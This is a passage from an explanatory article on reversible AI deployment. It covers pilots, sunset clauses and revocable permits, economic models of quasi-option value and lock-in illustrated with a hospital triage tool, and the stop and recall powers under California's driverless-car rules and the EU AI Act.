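# Reversible AI deployment through pilots, sunset clauses and revocable permits

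## What it means to undo an AI deployment

Reversible deployment means putting an AI system into real use while keeping a workable way to withdraw it. One example is a chatbot that New York City released for business owners in autumn 2023. The following spring, reporters showed that it gave unlawful advice, such as telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It stayed online until early 2026, when, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a new mayor seeking budget savings ended it and the city posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

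More than two years is a long test, and calling it a test had evidently done little to end it. Whether a deployment continues or ends when nobody makes a decision matters more than what the city calls it.

Deployment means real use, where a system's outputs affect people outside the developer's tests. Withdrawal means taking a deployed system out of use, whether or not an older arrangement replaces it. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, however, "withdrawal" means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market, and "recall" means pulling one that organisations already have.

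Suppose a hospital installs a triage tool in its emergency department. The tool reads each arriving patient's notes and vital signs and assigns an urgency score, which nurses used to do. After two years, an audit suggests that it scores older patients with infections too low, and the head of the department wants to remove it. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk, but the duties for listed systems do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national preparations. Until the duties apply, a European hospital's ability to remove such a tool depends heavily on the terms it negotiated.

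### The instruments and their defaults

A pilot is a deployment limited in size, place or time that an organisation runs to help it decide about wider use. The hospital might try the tool at one of its two intake desks for six months. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to report each AI use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) describes a pilot as a use "deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity", which is nearly circular. The reporting form has a field for the date a pilot started but none for the date it should end.

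Calling a deployment a pilot can also exempt it from some rules. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to agencies, exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, such as an impact assessment. The agency's chief AI officer has to certify the pilot, and the agency should let people opt out where possible and still apply the safeguards where practicable. The memo sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so a prolonged pilot could stay exempt as long as nobody disputes that it is "limited".

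In a staged rollout, the system expands in steps, and each step begins only after the previous one has been checked. The hospital might use the triage tool at one desk, then at both, then at its other site. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms test a product for a limited time, sometimes with some rules relaxed. In the EU version, the provider and the authority must agree on a plan that sets the conditions and the timeframe. The triage tool's vendor would normally apply for a place, and the testing would happen at the hospital.

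A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause in a single statute from general sunset laws. Gersen notes in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that statutes with an end date make up a significant portion of the legislative docket.

A revocable permit is official permission that the authority can restrict, suspend or end under stated conditions. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly to include a permit, a certificate, an approval or any other form of permission.

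These arrangements differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A pilot with a real end date stops by default, as do a sandbox test and any permission under a sunset clause. An outright purchase or a permit with no end date continues. In a staged rollout, the tool stays at its current stage until someone completes the next check. Whoever wants to depart from the default has to do the work. The worried department head must assemble the evidence and win the vote if the triage tool continues by default, but its supporters must do so if it stops by default. Shifting that burden to supporters is the attraction of end dates, but it also means a hospital can lose a good tool because a committee ran out of time.

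Some expiry dates do not automatically end a permission. Under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in the National Archives text, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while a timely and sufficient renewal application is pending. A permit holder who files on time can therefore continue past the expiry date until the agency decides, so the default changes from stopping to continuing. Waivers under OMB's memo fall between these two defaults. A chief AI officer who waives a safeguard can revoke the waiver at any time and must certify it again every year, but the memo states no consequence for a missed certification.

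Expiry ends the permission to use a tool but does not switch the tool off. Unless the vendor has built in a licence key that runs out, the triage tool will keep scoring patients until someone disconnects it.

### Stopping, restoring and repairing

Technicians could perhaps stop the triage tool in an afternoon by cutting its link to the patient record, but restoring the earlier arrangement takes longer. A rollback is a return to an earlier version of the system or to the way people did the work before it. It is quick only if someone has maintained an alternative, called a fallback, all along. The nurses who used to score patients may have moved to other wards, and newer nurses may never have done it without the tool. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* reports that a dozen nurses at Montefiore in New York say AI software replaced them. A hospital that had replaced its triage nurses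 with software would have nobody to score patients on the day it switched the software off.

Repairing the harm a tool has caused is a separate task from withdrawing it. In New York, taking the chatbot offline did nothing for any shop owner who had already acted on its advice about tips. At the hospital, some patients waited too long because of a low score. The hospital owes it to them to trace them through two years of records, and perhaps compensate them, whether or not it keeps the tool. Tracing them depends on good record-keeping. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 framework for hospitals, recommends that the institution keep its own record of which version was running, independent of the vendor's.

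A regulator can also stop a deployment partially or temporarily. It could restrict the triage permit to patients under 65, which would address the audit's findings and leave most of the service in place. It could suspend the permit, which would halt the tool but allow for its return. California did this in 2023, when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely and gave the company the steps to reinstatement. Or the regulator could revoke the permit, and the vendor would have to start again. A suspension needs return conditions, meaning the evidence or changes the authority will require before the system may operate again. Without them, the vendor cannot tell whether the suspension is temporary, and the regulator has no criteria to cite when the hospital asks for its tool back.

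### Expiry dates that point in opposite directions

A sunset clause in a law about the triage tool could end either the tool's use or a safeguard on it. If the law permits hospitals to use automated triage until the end of 2028 and lawmakers do nothing, hospitals lose that permission. If the law instead requires a nurse to confirm every automated score until the end of 2028 and lawmakers do nothing, hospitals can keep using the tools without the nurse's check.

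Some proposals of the second sort are very general. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Regulatory Sunset Act* (2025), a model bill for US states, would end every new rule after five years unless the legislature renews it by joint resolution or another termination schedule applies. The bill is not about AI, but it would cover a new state rule requiring the nurse's check. An expiry date can also apply to the overseers. OMB's memo sets up a council of chief AI officers to coordinate AI use across the government. The council ends after five years unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the memo sets no such date for the AI systems themselves. The number of sunset clauses in AI law is therefore a poor measure of caution unless one also checks what expires.

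### Four conditions for withdrawal

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) divides the capacity to stop a system into four parts: the technical means, the authority to use them, the evidence that justifies using them, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. For systems people already rely on, it makes sense to combine the last two and add the loss from withdrawal, because an authority may be able to stop a system, know that it should, and still find the loss too great. This gives four conditions for undoing a deployment: a technical means to stop, legal authority, timely evidence of a problem, and a bearable loss from withdrawal.

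For the triage tool, the technical means is a way to disconnect it without taking down the patient record it feeds. That may not exist if the vendor has built the tool into the record system. Perez also points out that in some settings, such as process plants, an abrupt stop causes the harm it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut down in sequence. The same seems true of an emergency department on a busy night.

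Legal authority means that an identifiable person or body is allowed to order the stop. The cardiovascular framework calls for a named clinical owner and an oversight body, and it keeps the hospital responsible even when the vendor supplies the updates.

Timely evidence is hard to get. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, found that only eight of its 20 studies had evaluated tools in live or prospective emergency settings. It also found that when researchers did so across several sites, the tools performed worse than they had in retrospective benchmarks. The hospital will therefore have to collect its own figures. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, advises specifying in advance which thresholds would trigger suspension. But once nurses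 stop scoring patients themselves, the hospital loses the comparison that would show the tool getting worse.

Withdrawal cost is everything lost by ending the deployment, including service, investment, skills and political support. It grows as staff, users or other systems become less able to do without the tool (dependence), and as early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt (path dependence).

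Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was conceivable but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing. Legal gaps outnumber technical ones in large part because a coding rule counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Incident databases also seldom include quiet, successful stops. The other 340 cases are more relevant to withdrawal because, by Perez's coding, someone could have stopped the system and did not. The evidence might have been weak, or nobody might have wanted to accept the downsides of stopping, but the coding does not distinguish between these explanations.

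New York's chatbot looks like one of these. The city could take it down at any time, and within about six months reporters had shown that it gave businesses illegal advice. Days after the first story, Mayor Eric Adams defended keeping it online while conceding that its answers were "wrong in some areas", the Associated Press reported in *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Withdrawing it took almost two more years. The obstacle was plausibly political, since Adams would have had to admit a failure, while the next mayor could present the withdrawal as saving money. If so, how hard it is to withdraw a system depends on who is in office, and an election can change that overnight.

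### Removing the triage tool after two years

The table shows who would have to act under four arrangements. The pilot and the sunset clause both run for two years, and the permit has no end date.

| Arrangement | If nobody decides anything | To remove the tool | To keep the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent purchase | It runs on | The department head makes the case, the hospital board votes, lawyers end the contract, technicians disconnect the tool | No one need act |
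| Pilot | The hospital's approval ends | Technicians disconnect the tool on the date | The tool's supporters show results and the board votes to adopt it |
| Sunset clause in a regional law allowing automated triage | Permission ends for every hospital in the region | Each hospital disconnects its own tool | Lawmakers pass a renewal |
| Revocable permit | It runs on | The regulator builds a case and revokes, then the hospital disconnects the tool | The hospital keeps meeting the conditions |

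The regulator's row leaves out the most procedure. If this were a US federal licence, the agency would first have to give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety required otherwise. A tool that underestimates how sick patients are might well fit the exception, but the agency would have to be ready to defend that judgment.

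In every row, a nurse has to be available to take over the desk. The default determines who has to argue for a change, but it doesn't by itself make withdrawal easier. A two-year pilot across the whole department, with the triage nurses reassigned, would be about as hard to reverse as a purchase, and the board would probably vote to extend it. A six-month pilot at one desk keeps nurses scoring patients at the other, so the hospital has both a fallback and a comparison. If the hospital ran the pilot as formal research, *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a 2026 framework for ethics boards, would also require written suspension triggers and a decommissioning plan in advance.

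### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of evidence covers all four conditions. Theorists can explain why the option to reverse a deployment has value, but not how often people use it. Records of temporary laws provide such frequencies, though largely from fields other than AI. Legal texts establish who may stop a system, and case reports show who did, mostly in episodes dramatic enough to make the news. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of an end date on public support, but the respondents have nothing to lose when the date arrives. An evaluation of a pilot may establish that a tool worked without anyone having tried to remove it. Studies of sudden loss of access come closest to measuring dependence, but an outage is a poor substitute for a planned handover. Political histories explain who fought over a withdrawal, one case at a time.

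Collections of cancelled systems should fill the gap, but they depend on someone having kept records. Under OMB's reporting rules, a US agency must list a retired AI use in one inventory after its last year of operation and may then leave it out.

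## Theories of the value of turning back

The economic theory of reversible choices began with decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area that cannot be restored afterwards and whose value is not yet known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked a similar question about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

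Both analyses imply that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't dislike risk. Using the average assumes that the planner will do the same thing whatever happens. But a planner who has kept the forest can wait for better information and build only if building turns out to be worthwhile, so the value of keeping it includes the good outcomes of building and excludes most of the bad ones.

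Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, works it out for two periods. If B is the second-period benefit of developing the land, and leaving it alone is worth 0, then

quasi-option value = E[max(0, B)] − max(0, E[B])

where E is the average over the possible outcomes. In the first term the planner learns B and then picks the better action. In the second the planner has to pick on the average alone. The first can never be smaller, because a planner who has the information could always ignore it. The OECD points out that irreversibility and uncertainty are not enough to create this value, since there must also be a chance to learn more. If nothing will ever reveal B, waiting gains nothing.

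### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's triage tool is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. In each of two periods, a good tool yields +10 and a bad one yields −20, in whatever unit the hospital uses to weigh patients' health against money. After the first period, everyone knows whether the tool is good or bad.

If the hospital can never remove the tool, the average per period is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the launch is worth −4 over two periods. If the hospital can withdraw the tool after the first period, a good tool still earns 20 in total, while a bad one does 20 of harm and then costs c to remove. The launch is then worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × (20 + c) = 4 − 0.4c.

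If the withdrawal cost c is 5, the value of launching is 2, so a tool that was not worth launching before now is. If c is 15, the value is −2 and the hospital should not launch. Had it launched anyway, it would still remove a bad tool, since the withdrawal cost of 15 is less than the 20 of harm to come. Launching breaks even when c is 10.

If c is 25, the formula gives −6, but the hospital can do better by keeping the bad tool, because removing it costs more than the remaining harm. The launch is then worth −4, the same as with no exit at all. This result depends on how long the tool has left to run. If there were a third period, the remaining harm would be 40, and paying 25 to stop it would make sense.

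A pilot changes these numbers considerably. Suppose the hospital first runs the tool at one tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the benefit, harm and removal cost, and expands it fully in the second period if it is good. The first period is worth −0.2 on average. A good tool (probability 0.6) then adds 10, and a bad one (probability 0.4) costs c/10 to remove, so the total is 5.8 − 0.04c. If c is 25, removing the pilot would cost 2.5 to prevent 2 of harm, so the hospital leaves it running at its small scale and the total is 5.0.

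| Cost of withdrawing at full scale (c) | Full launch | Pilot at one tenth, expanded if good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 15 | −2 | 5.2 |
| 25 | −4 (bad tool kept) | 5.0 (bad pilot kept) |

The pilot cuts the loss from a bad first period from 20 to 2, but it also cuts the gain from a good one from 10 to 1. If c is 5, the full launch does better on average when the chance of a good tool is above about 71%. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found a similar pattern in a more general model, where irreversibility mainly favours starting small but a fixed cost for each later expansion can make a larger start better.

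### Waiting, trying and what a pilot can reveal

If the information arrived by itself, the hospital would do even better by waiting a period and then launching only a tool it knew to be good, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it waited and learned nothing, launching would still lose 2 on average, so it would never launch and would get 0. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two results, which is 6.

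Irreversible action can still be the best choice when the quasi-option value is positive. If the chance of a good tool were 0.9, launching at once with no exit would be worth 14, waiting and learning would be worth 9, and waiting without learning would be worth 7. The quasi-option value would be 2, the difference between the last two figures, but the hospital should still launch at once. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value that the economists Dixit and Pindyck use for business investment, which measures the net gain from postponing. Here that gain is zero. Fisher had argued that the two measures were equivalent, and they do coincide in some cases, including the original example, where the chance of a good tool was 0.6.

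Waiting is often not enough to learn about an AI system. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish "independent learning", which happens without development, from "dependent learning", which requires it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Scientists can study a forest's plants without felling it, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions were like this. A triage tool falls between the two, because the hospital can test it on old records, but tools have done worse in live use across several sites than such tests suggested. The theory favours some use when there is no other way to get the information.

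A pilot might not reveal everything that full-scale use would, although the pilot column assumes that a tenth of the scale is enough. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000 and the pilot sees 1,000 patients, there is a 37% chance that the fault never appears. With 10,000 patients, the chance is below 0.01%. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, also points out that some effects appear only once people have built other things around a technology. For example, a pilot at one desk can't show what happens when no nurse in the building scores patients any more.

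The pilot's value in this example is quite sensitive to misleading results. Suppose half of all bad tools look good in the pilot and the hospital expands them. With c at 5, the pilot's value falls from 5.6 to 1.7, slightly less than the value of launching at full scale and learning whether the tool is good or bad.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows c in advance, that c stays the same while the tool runs, and that the people in charge act on bad news as soon as they have it. It assumes too that benefits to later patients can offset harm to patients in the first period, which many people would reject. The arithmetic can find the values at which a decision changes, but somebody has to supply the 0.6 and the 25 from elsewhere. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the general result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very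 unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge attacked the assumption that c stays the same. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that early in a technology's life people can change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, call this argument the most frequently invoked part of his work.

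In the triage example, suppose c rises from 5 to 25 during the first period because the triage nurses have left and other software now reads the tool's scores. The launch, which looked worth 2, is then worth −4. The hospital learns that the tool is bad in the same year that it loses the ability to act on that knowledge.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, so his remedies aim to keep the cost of correction low. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, gives Collingridge's definition of a corrigible decision as one where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and at little expense. Collingridge also described this as flexibility, or keeping a range of options open. This means preferring many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs where nobody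 knows what a correction would cost. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power, the US space shuttle and system-built tower blocks.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive. Croy's main objection is that a developer who follows Collingridge's advice cannot tell how much to spend on corrigibility. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that a less flexible path can be just as reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure.

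This is a good objection to corrigibility as a universal rule. It seems weaker for something like the triage tool, where much of the difficulty of withdrawing it is foreseeable from the start. The hospital knows how many nurses it will reassign and the termination terms in its contract. Croy's conclusion is compatible with this, since he thinks prediction is a matter of degree and recommends that at least some of the options under development be corrigible.

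Genus and Stirling find a different gap in Collingridge's account. He wanted the people a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but he did not explain how to identify them or how they would gain influence. The triage example has the same problem because it uses a single value for c, although a vendor, a nurse and a patient would each choose a different one.

### Increasing returns and the dispute over lock-in

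Withdrawal can also become harder because of what other people adopt. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which each technology improves as more people use it.

In a simplified version, hospitals choose between two triage systems, A and B, one at a time and in random order. Half prefer A by 5 points and half prefer B by 5. Each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a system's value, since more staff know it and more suppliers support it. At first every hospital picks its favourite, but by chance a run of hospitals that prefer A gives A a lead. Once A leads by more than 5 hospitals, even a hospital that prefers B gains more from A's larger user base than it loses by giving up its favourite, so every later hospital picks A and the lead keeps growing.

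A need not be the better system for this to happen. Arthur concluded that the outcome is not necessarily efficient, that nobody could predict it from ordinary facts about supply and demand, and that standard taxes or subsidies will not easily change it. The subsidy needed grows with A's lead. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 point brings the next B-preferring hospital back to B when A leads by 6, but it takes more than 95 points when A leads by 100.

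In 1985, the historian Paul David had told a similar story about the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout most machines had, and offices bought those machines because most typists knew how to use them. Retraining was costly enough to keep them from switching to another layout. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur developed his model, still presents QWERTY and the VHS videotape as inferior products that won.

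Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the history in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was weak, that its inventor had been involved in some of the most favourable tests, and that a later US government study found no advantage in retraining typists. They also objected to the concept of lock-in. Everyone is stuck with the past in some sense. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, lock-in is an economic failure only if people are locked in to "something bad", or at least locked out of something better. Liebowitz and Margolis wanted proof that a better option was known and that switching would have been worth its cost, and they thought proven cases were rare.

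David replied that this standard nearly rules out failures by definition. If switching is now too expensive to be worthwhile, the case does not count as a failure, even though early adoption created that expense. Railway gauges are a less contested example than keyboards. Australia's colonies built railways with different gauges, so passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962. The disadvantage was obvious for decades, but no railway could remove it alone.

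The dispute over QWERTY matters less for withdrawal. When the exit cost c is 25, keeping the bad triage tool is the hospital's best choice after the first period, and Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly say that nothing is inefficient at that point. But an arrangement that held c at 5 would have been worth 6 more at the outset. The sceptics' work is a reason to doubt that a system people have stuck with must be bad, but it gives the hospital little reason to ignore the exit cost before signing.

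### Laws that end unless someone renews them

Gersen applies similar reasoning to statutes in his theory of temporary legislation. A legislature that passes a permanent law about a new risk decides once, when it knows least. With a temporary law, lawmakers decide again after seeing how the law has worked. They also gain more influence over the agency that runs the programme, because renewal requires a fresh majority and they can make it depend on the agency's performance. Gersen argues for a presumption in favour of temporary laws for newly recognised risks.

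How often lawmakers let such laws lapse is an empirical question, but we can use the triage example to work out when an expiry date would help. With c at 5, leaving a bad tool in place through inaction wastes 15, and ending a good one through inaction also wastes 15 (10 of lost benefit and 5 of removal cost). Good tools are more common, at 0.6 against 0.4. An expiry date therefore helps only if a bad tool is more than one and a half times as likely to stay in place through inaction without one as a good tool is to end through inaction with one. That is plausible where a system has powerful defenders and scattered critics. It is less plausible for a useful but dull service that no legislator will make time to defend.

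### The cost to investors

The best argument against revocable permits also comes from the theory of irreversible choice. A vendor often can't recover what it spends, so it too has reason to wait. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* showed that uncertainty makes waiting for information more valuable and so reduces current investment. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* concluded that a government that wants investment may do better to offer "stability and credibility" than tax incentives. Both papers are about capital spending in general, but a permit that an official can cancel is an obvious source of the uncertainty they describe.

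Suppose the triage vendor must spend 12 to adapt its tool to the hospital's records and would earn 8 in each of two periods, for a profit of 4. If the vendor thinks there is a 60% chance that the regulator will revoke the permit after the first period, its expected profit is 8 + 0.4 × 8 − 12, or −0.8, so it stays away and the hospital never finds out whether the tool was any good. If the vendor puts the chance at 10%, its expected profit is 3.2 and it goes ahead.

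How much a revocable permit deters vendors therefore depends on what can trigger revocation. If only evidence of harm can, a vendor with good reason to trust its tool has little to fear, and the permit mostly deters vendors who doubt their own products. If a change of minister is enough, the permit deters all vendors. Clear grounds for revocation and published conditions for reinstatement should reduce the deterrent while preserving the power to stop a deployment.

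Compensation is a more awkward remedy. Paying the vendor its lost 8 would remove the risk, but if the money came out of the hospital's budget, the hospital's withdrawal cost would rise from 5 to 13, and the value of the launch to the hospital would fall from +2 to −1.2. For society as a whole the payment is only a transfer, but the hospital decides whether to stop.

### Partial rollback in a model of government AI

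Two models from 2026 try to explain why c rises after deployment. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that expands AI-assisted administration under temporary pressure, such as a budget squeeze, and a later government that wants to undo some of the expansion. Peterson worries about political abuse because agencies standardise the checks that AI decisions must pass to make those decisions defensible, and a future leader with bad intentions can learn from inside how to get harmful actions through them.

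In the model, the probability that such a leader succeeds by this route is 1 − exp(−(μ + ηxs)), where x is the scale of the system, s is how standardised its checks are, η is larger when safeguards are weaker, and μ is the vulnerability that would exist anyway. The later government can reduce s, but each further reduction costs at least as much as the last, and every reduction costs more in a larger system. Under the conditions Peterson sets, the government makes some repairs but stops before the risk falls back below the level of concern.

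In an invented example, μ is 0.1, ηx is 2, and the level of concern is a 50% chance of successful abuse. If the temporary expansion leaves s at 0.8, the chance is about 82%. Cutting s to 0.5 lowers it to 67%. Getting to 50% would require an s of about 0.3, and by then the extra repair may not seem worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Peterson treats the installed scale as sunk, so the later government can redesign the system but cannot shrink it or switch it off. The proof also assumes that, by the time repair reaches the safe level, the next step costs more than any benefit still available. Given that, incomplete repair follows almost directly. The model shows that a well-meaning government could rationally stop before repair is complete, but it does not estimate how often governments do.

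### Slow recovery of human skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the other side of dependence, the people who used to do the work. They start from three axioms: learning requires some existing capability, learning requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. With human capability H and the share of work delegated to AI D, both between 0 and 1, their main equation is

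dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, at rate α, which happens only on the share of work people still do themselves. The second is forgetting, at rate β. The small number ε stands for what people could relearn from almost nothing, through training programmes or written procedures. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person and when others are delegating too.

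If the hospital now removes the AI, D drops to zero and forgetting stops. But nurses who have lost most of their skill relearn slowly at first, because learning builds on the skill they still have. In the simulations, recovery takes 28 time units when ε is 0.25 and 77.8 when it is 0.01.

Park and colleagues call the loss practically irreversible when ε is small, and put the recovery time at roughly 1/(αε), but their own results suggest the loss is less severe. By that formula, recovery should take 25 times as long at the lower value of ε, but in their results it takes only 2.8 times as long. Once people practise again, capability in the equation grows roughly in proportion to itself, so starting from a low level delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. A long delay may still be as bad as a permanent loss for a hospital that needs triage nurses right away.

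In simulations, the model also predicts that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert level. Park and colleagues say the evidence does not yet support this threshold, which they regard as a hypothesis. They fitted the forgetting rates to measured losses of skill in fields such as endoscopy and aviation, but each fit used a single observation, which cannot test the shape of a curve.

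In Park and colleagues' simulations of compulsory practice, with AI at 90% of expert level, human capability settles at 0.159 if nobody has to practise and at 0.305 if people do a fifth of their tasks unaided. That is 92% more capability, as they report, but still less than a third of full skill. Even at two fifths, it reaches only 0.528. If the model is roughly right, a hospital that wants its nurses to be able to take back the triage desk would need them to practise much more than one day a week.

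## What the law lets authorities stop and reopen

Nurses who have kept up their skills can take over triage from an AI system, but someone needs the legal authority to order the handover. Laws differ on who has this authority, what they must show before using it and how long the operator has to object. Many laws do not cover how a stopped system can return to use.

### California's permits for driverless cars

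California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for deploying them commercially. Until April 2026, it could suspend or revoke a permit but could not narrow one, for example by ordering a smaller fleet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes how, when Cruise's robotaxis were blocking emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

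The old grounds for stopping a company were broad. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*, the testing rule, the California DMV could act on anything a company did or failed to do that made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. It had to give 15 days' notice unless the safety of people on the road required immediate action. Section 228.20 of the DMV's *Article 3.8*, the deployment rules, required 30 days' notice for problems such as inadequate insurance or a misleading application. The DMV could suspend a deployment permit immediately on six other grounds, including misrepresented safety information and an open federal recall.

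The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 add a power to restrict permits. They also change the wording of some older powers, as the table shows for deployment permits.

| | Earlier rules (section 228.20) | Rules adopted in April 2026 (sections 228.22 to 228.26) |
|---|---|---|
| Available measures | Suspend or revoke | Restrict, suspend or revoke |
| Ordinary notice | 30 days | 30 days |
| Measures available without notice | Suspend | Restrict, suspend or revoke |
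| Safety ground for acting without notice | Vehicles are "not safe for the public's operation" | Deployment "poses an imminent hazard" |
| Condition for return | DMV verifies that the company has taken action to correct the problem | Company describes how it has addressed the problem, and the DMV is satisfied |

The California DMV can now reduce the size of a company's fleet in an area, limit it to certain roads, weather or hours, or require a person in the vehicle. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also mentions speed limits, which are not in the rule's list, but that list is open-ended. Restrictions let the DMV act with less disruption than a full suspension. According to the Assembly paper, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, so a full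 suspension would take away a service that many people use. An order to stay off the road in heavy rain would leave most of it running.

The change to the safety ground may instead slow the DMV down. A car that mishandles an unusual junction could be unsafe without being an imminent hazard, and the DMV might now have to give 30 days' notice before suspending it. In what looks like a drafting error, the ground that covers an "unreasonable risk" refers to the company's "testing", even though it appears in the deployment rules. A company that had broken no other rule could plausibly argue that this ground does not apply to its commercial service. Covington, a law firm that advises manufacturers, reads the ground as covering deployment too, and notes that the rules never define "unreasonable risk".

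A company that receives 30 days' notice of an order has ten days to request a hearing. If it does, the order doesn't take effect until the case is decided. If the order is immediate, the company has five days to request a hearing and the DMV must hold it within 21 days, but the order stays in force until the decision. In both cases, the DMV's director or a department employee decides.

The DMV must lift the order once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. This gives the company a claim to return, but the rules don't set a deadline for the DMV's decision or specify what evidence would be enough. California's rules for testing permits are looser. A suspended company must stop testing until it "has described" how it addressed the problem. That wording doesn't require the DMV to agree that the problem has been addressed, though the department would presumably insist on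 this anyway.

A testing permit expires unless it is renewed, but a deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Companies therefore stop needing renewals just as their services start to attract regular customers. They still need approval before they add new areas, change their hours or raise their top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

Local emergency officials have the fastest power in the rules. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to send a company an electronic message marking off an area, such as the scene of a fire, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The officials do not have to prove that the cars did anything wrong, and the order expires at the end of the period they set.

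### Withdrawal under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places the first duty to stop a high-risk system on its provider and the organisation using it. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets a human overseer bring the system to a safe halt. Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. For the triage tool, the vendor would be responsible for building in the stop function and acting on breaches, and the hospital would be responsible for suspending use.

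Under Article 79, if a national authority has good reason to think a system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, Article 82 lets the authority require measures to remove the danger.

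Perez objects that no public authority has any power over the stop function in Article 14. This is true, but it may matter less than it seems. As Perez also notes, the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, so an authority that can't stop a hospital's tool directly can still order a recall that disables it. The more serious gap is that the Act has no procedure for an authority to check a repaired system and approve its restart, although a system that the operator brings into compliance can presumably go back into service.

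Another gap is that for 16 months authorities can enforce the Act but have few high-risk duties to enforce. Perez gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for their powers under Articles 82 and 83, but the postponed duties for listed systems such as emergency triage, including those in Articles 14, 20 and 26, start only in December 2027. A triage tool that counts as a medical device would still be subject to the separate rules for medical devices.

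The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

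### US licences that outlast their expiry dates

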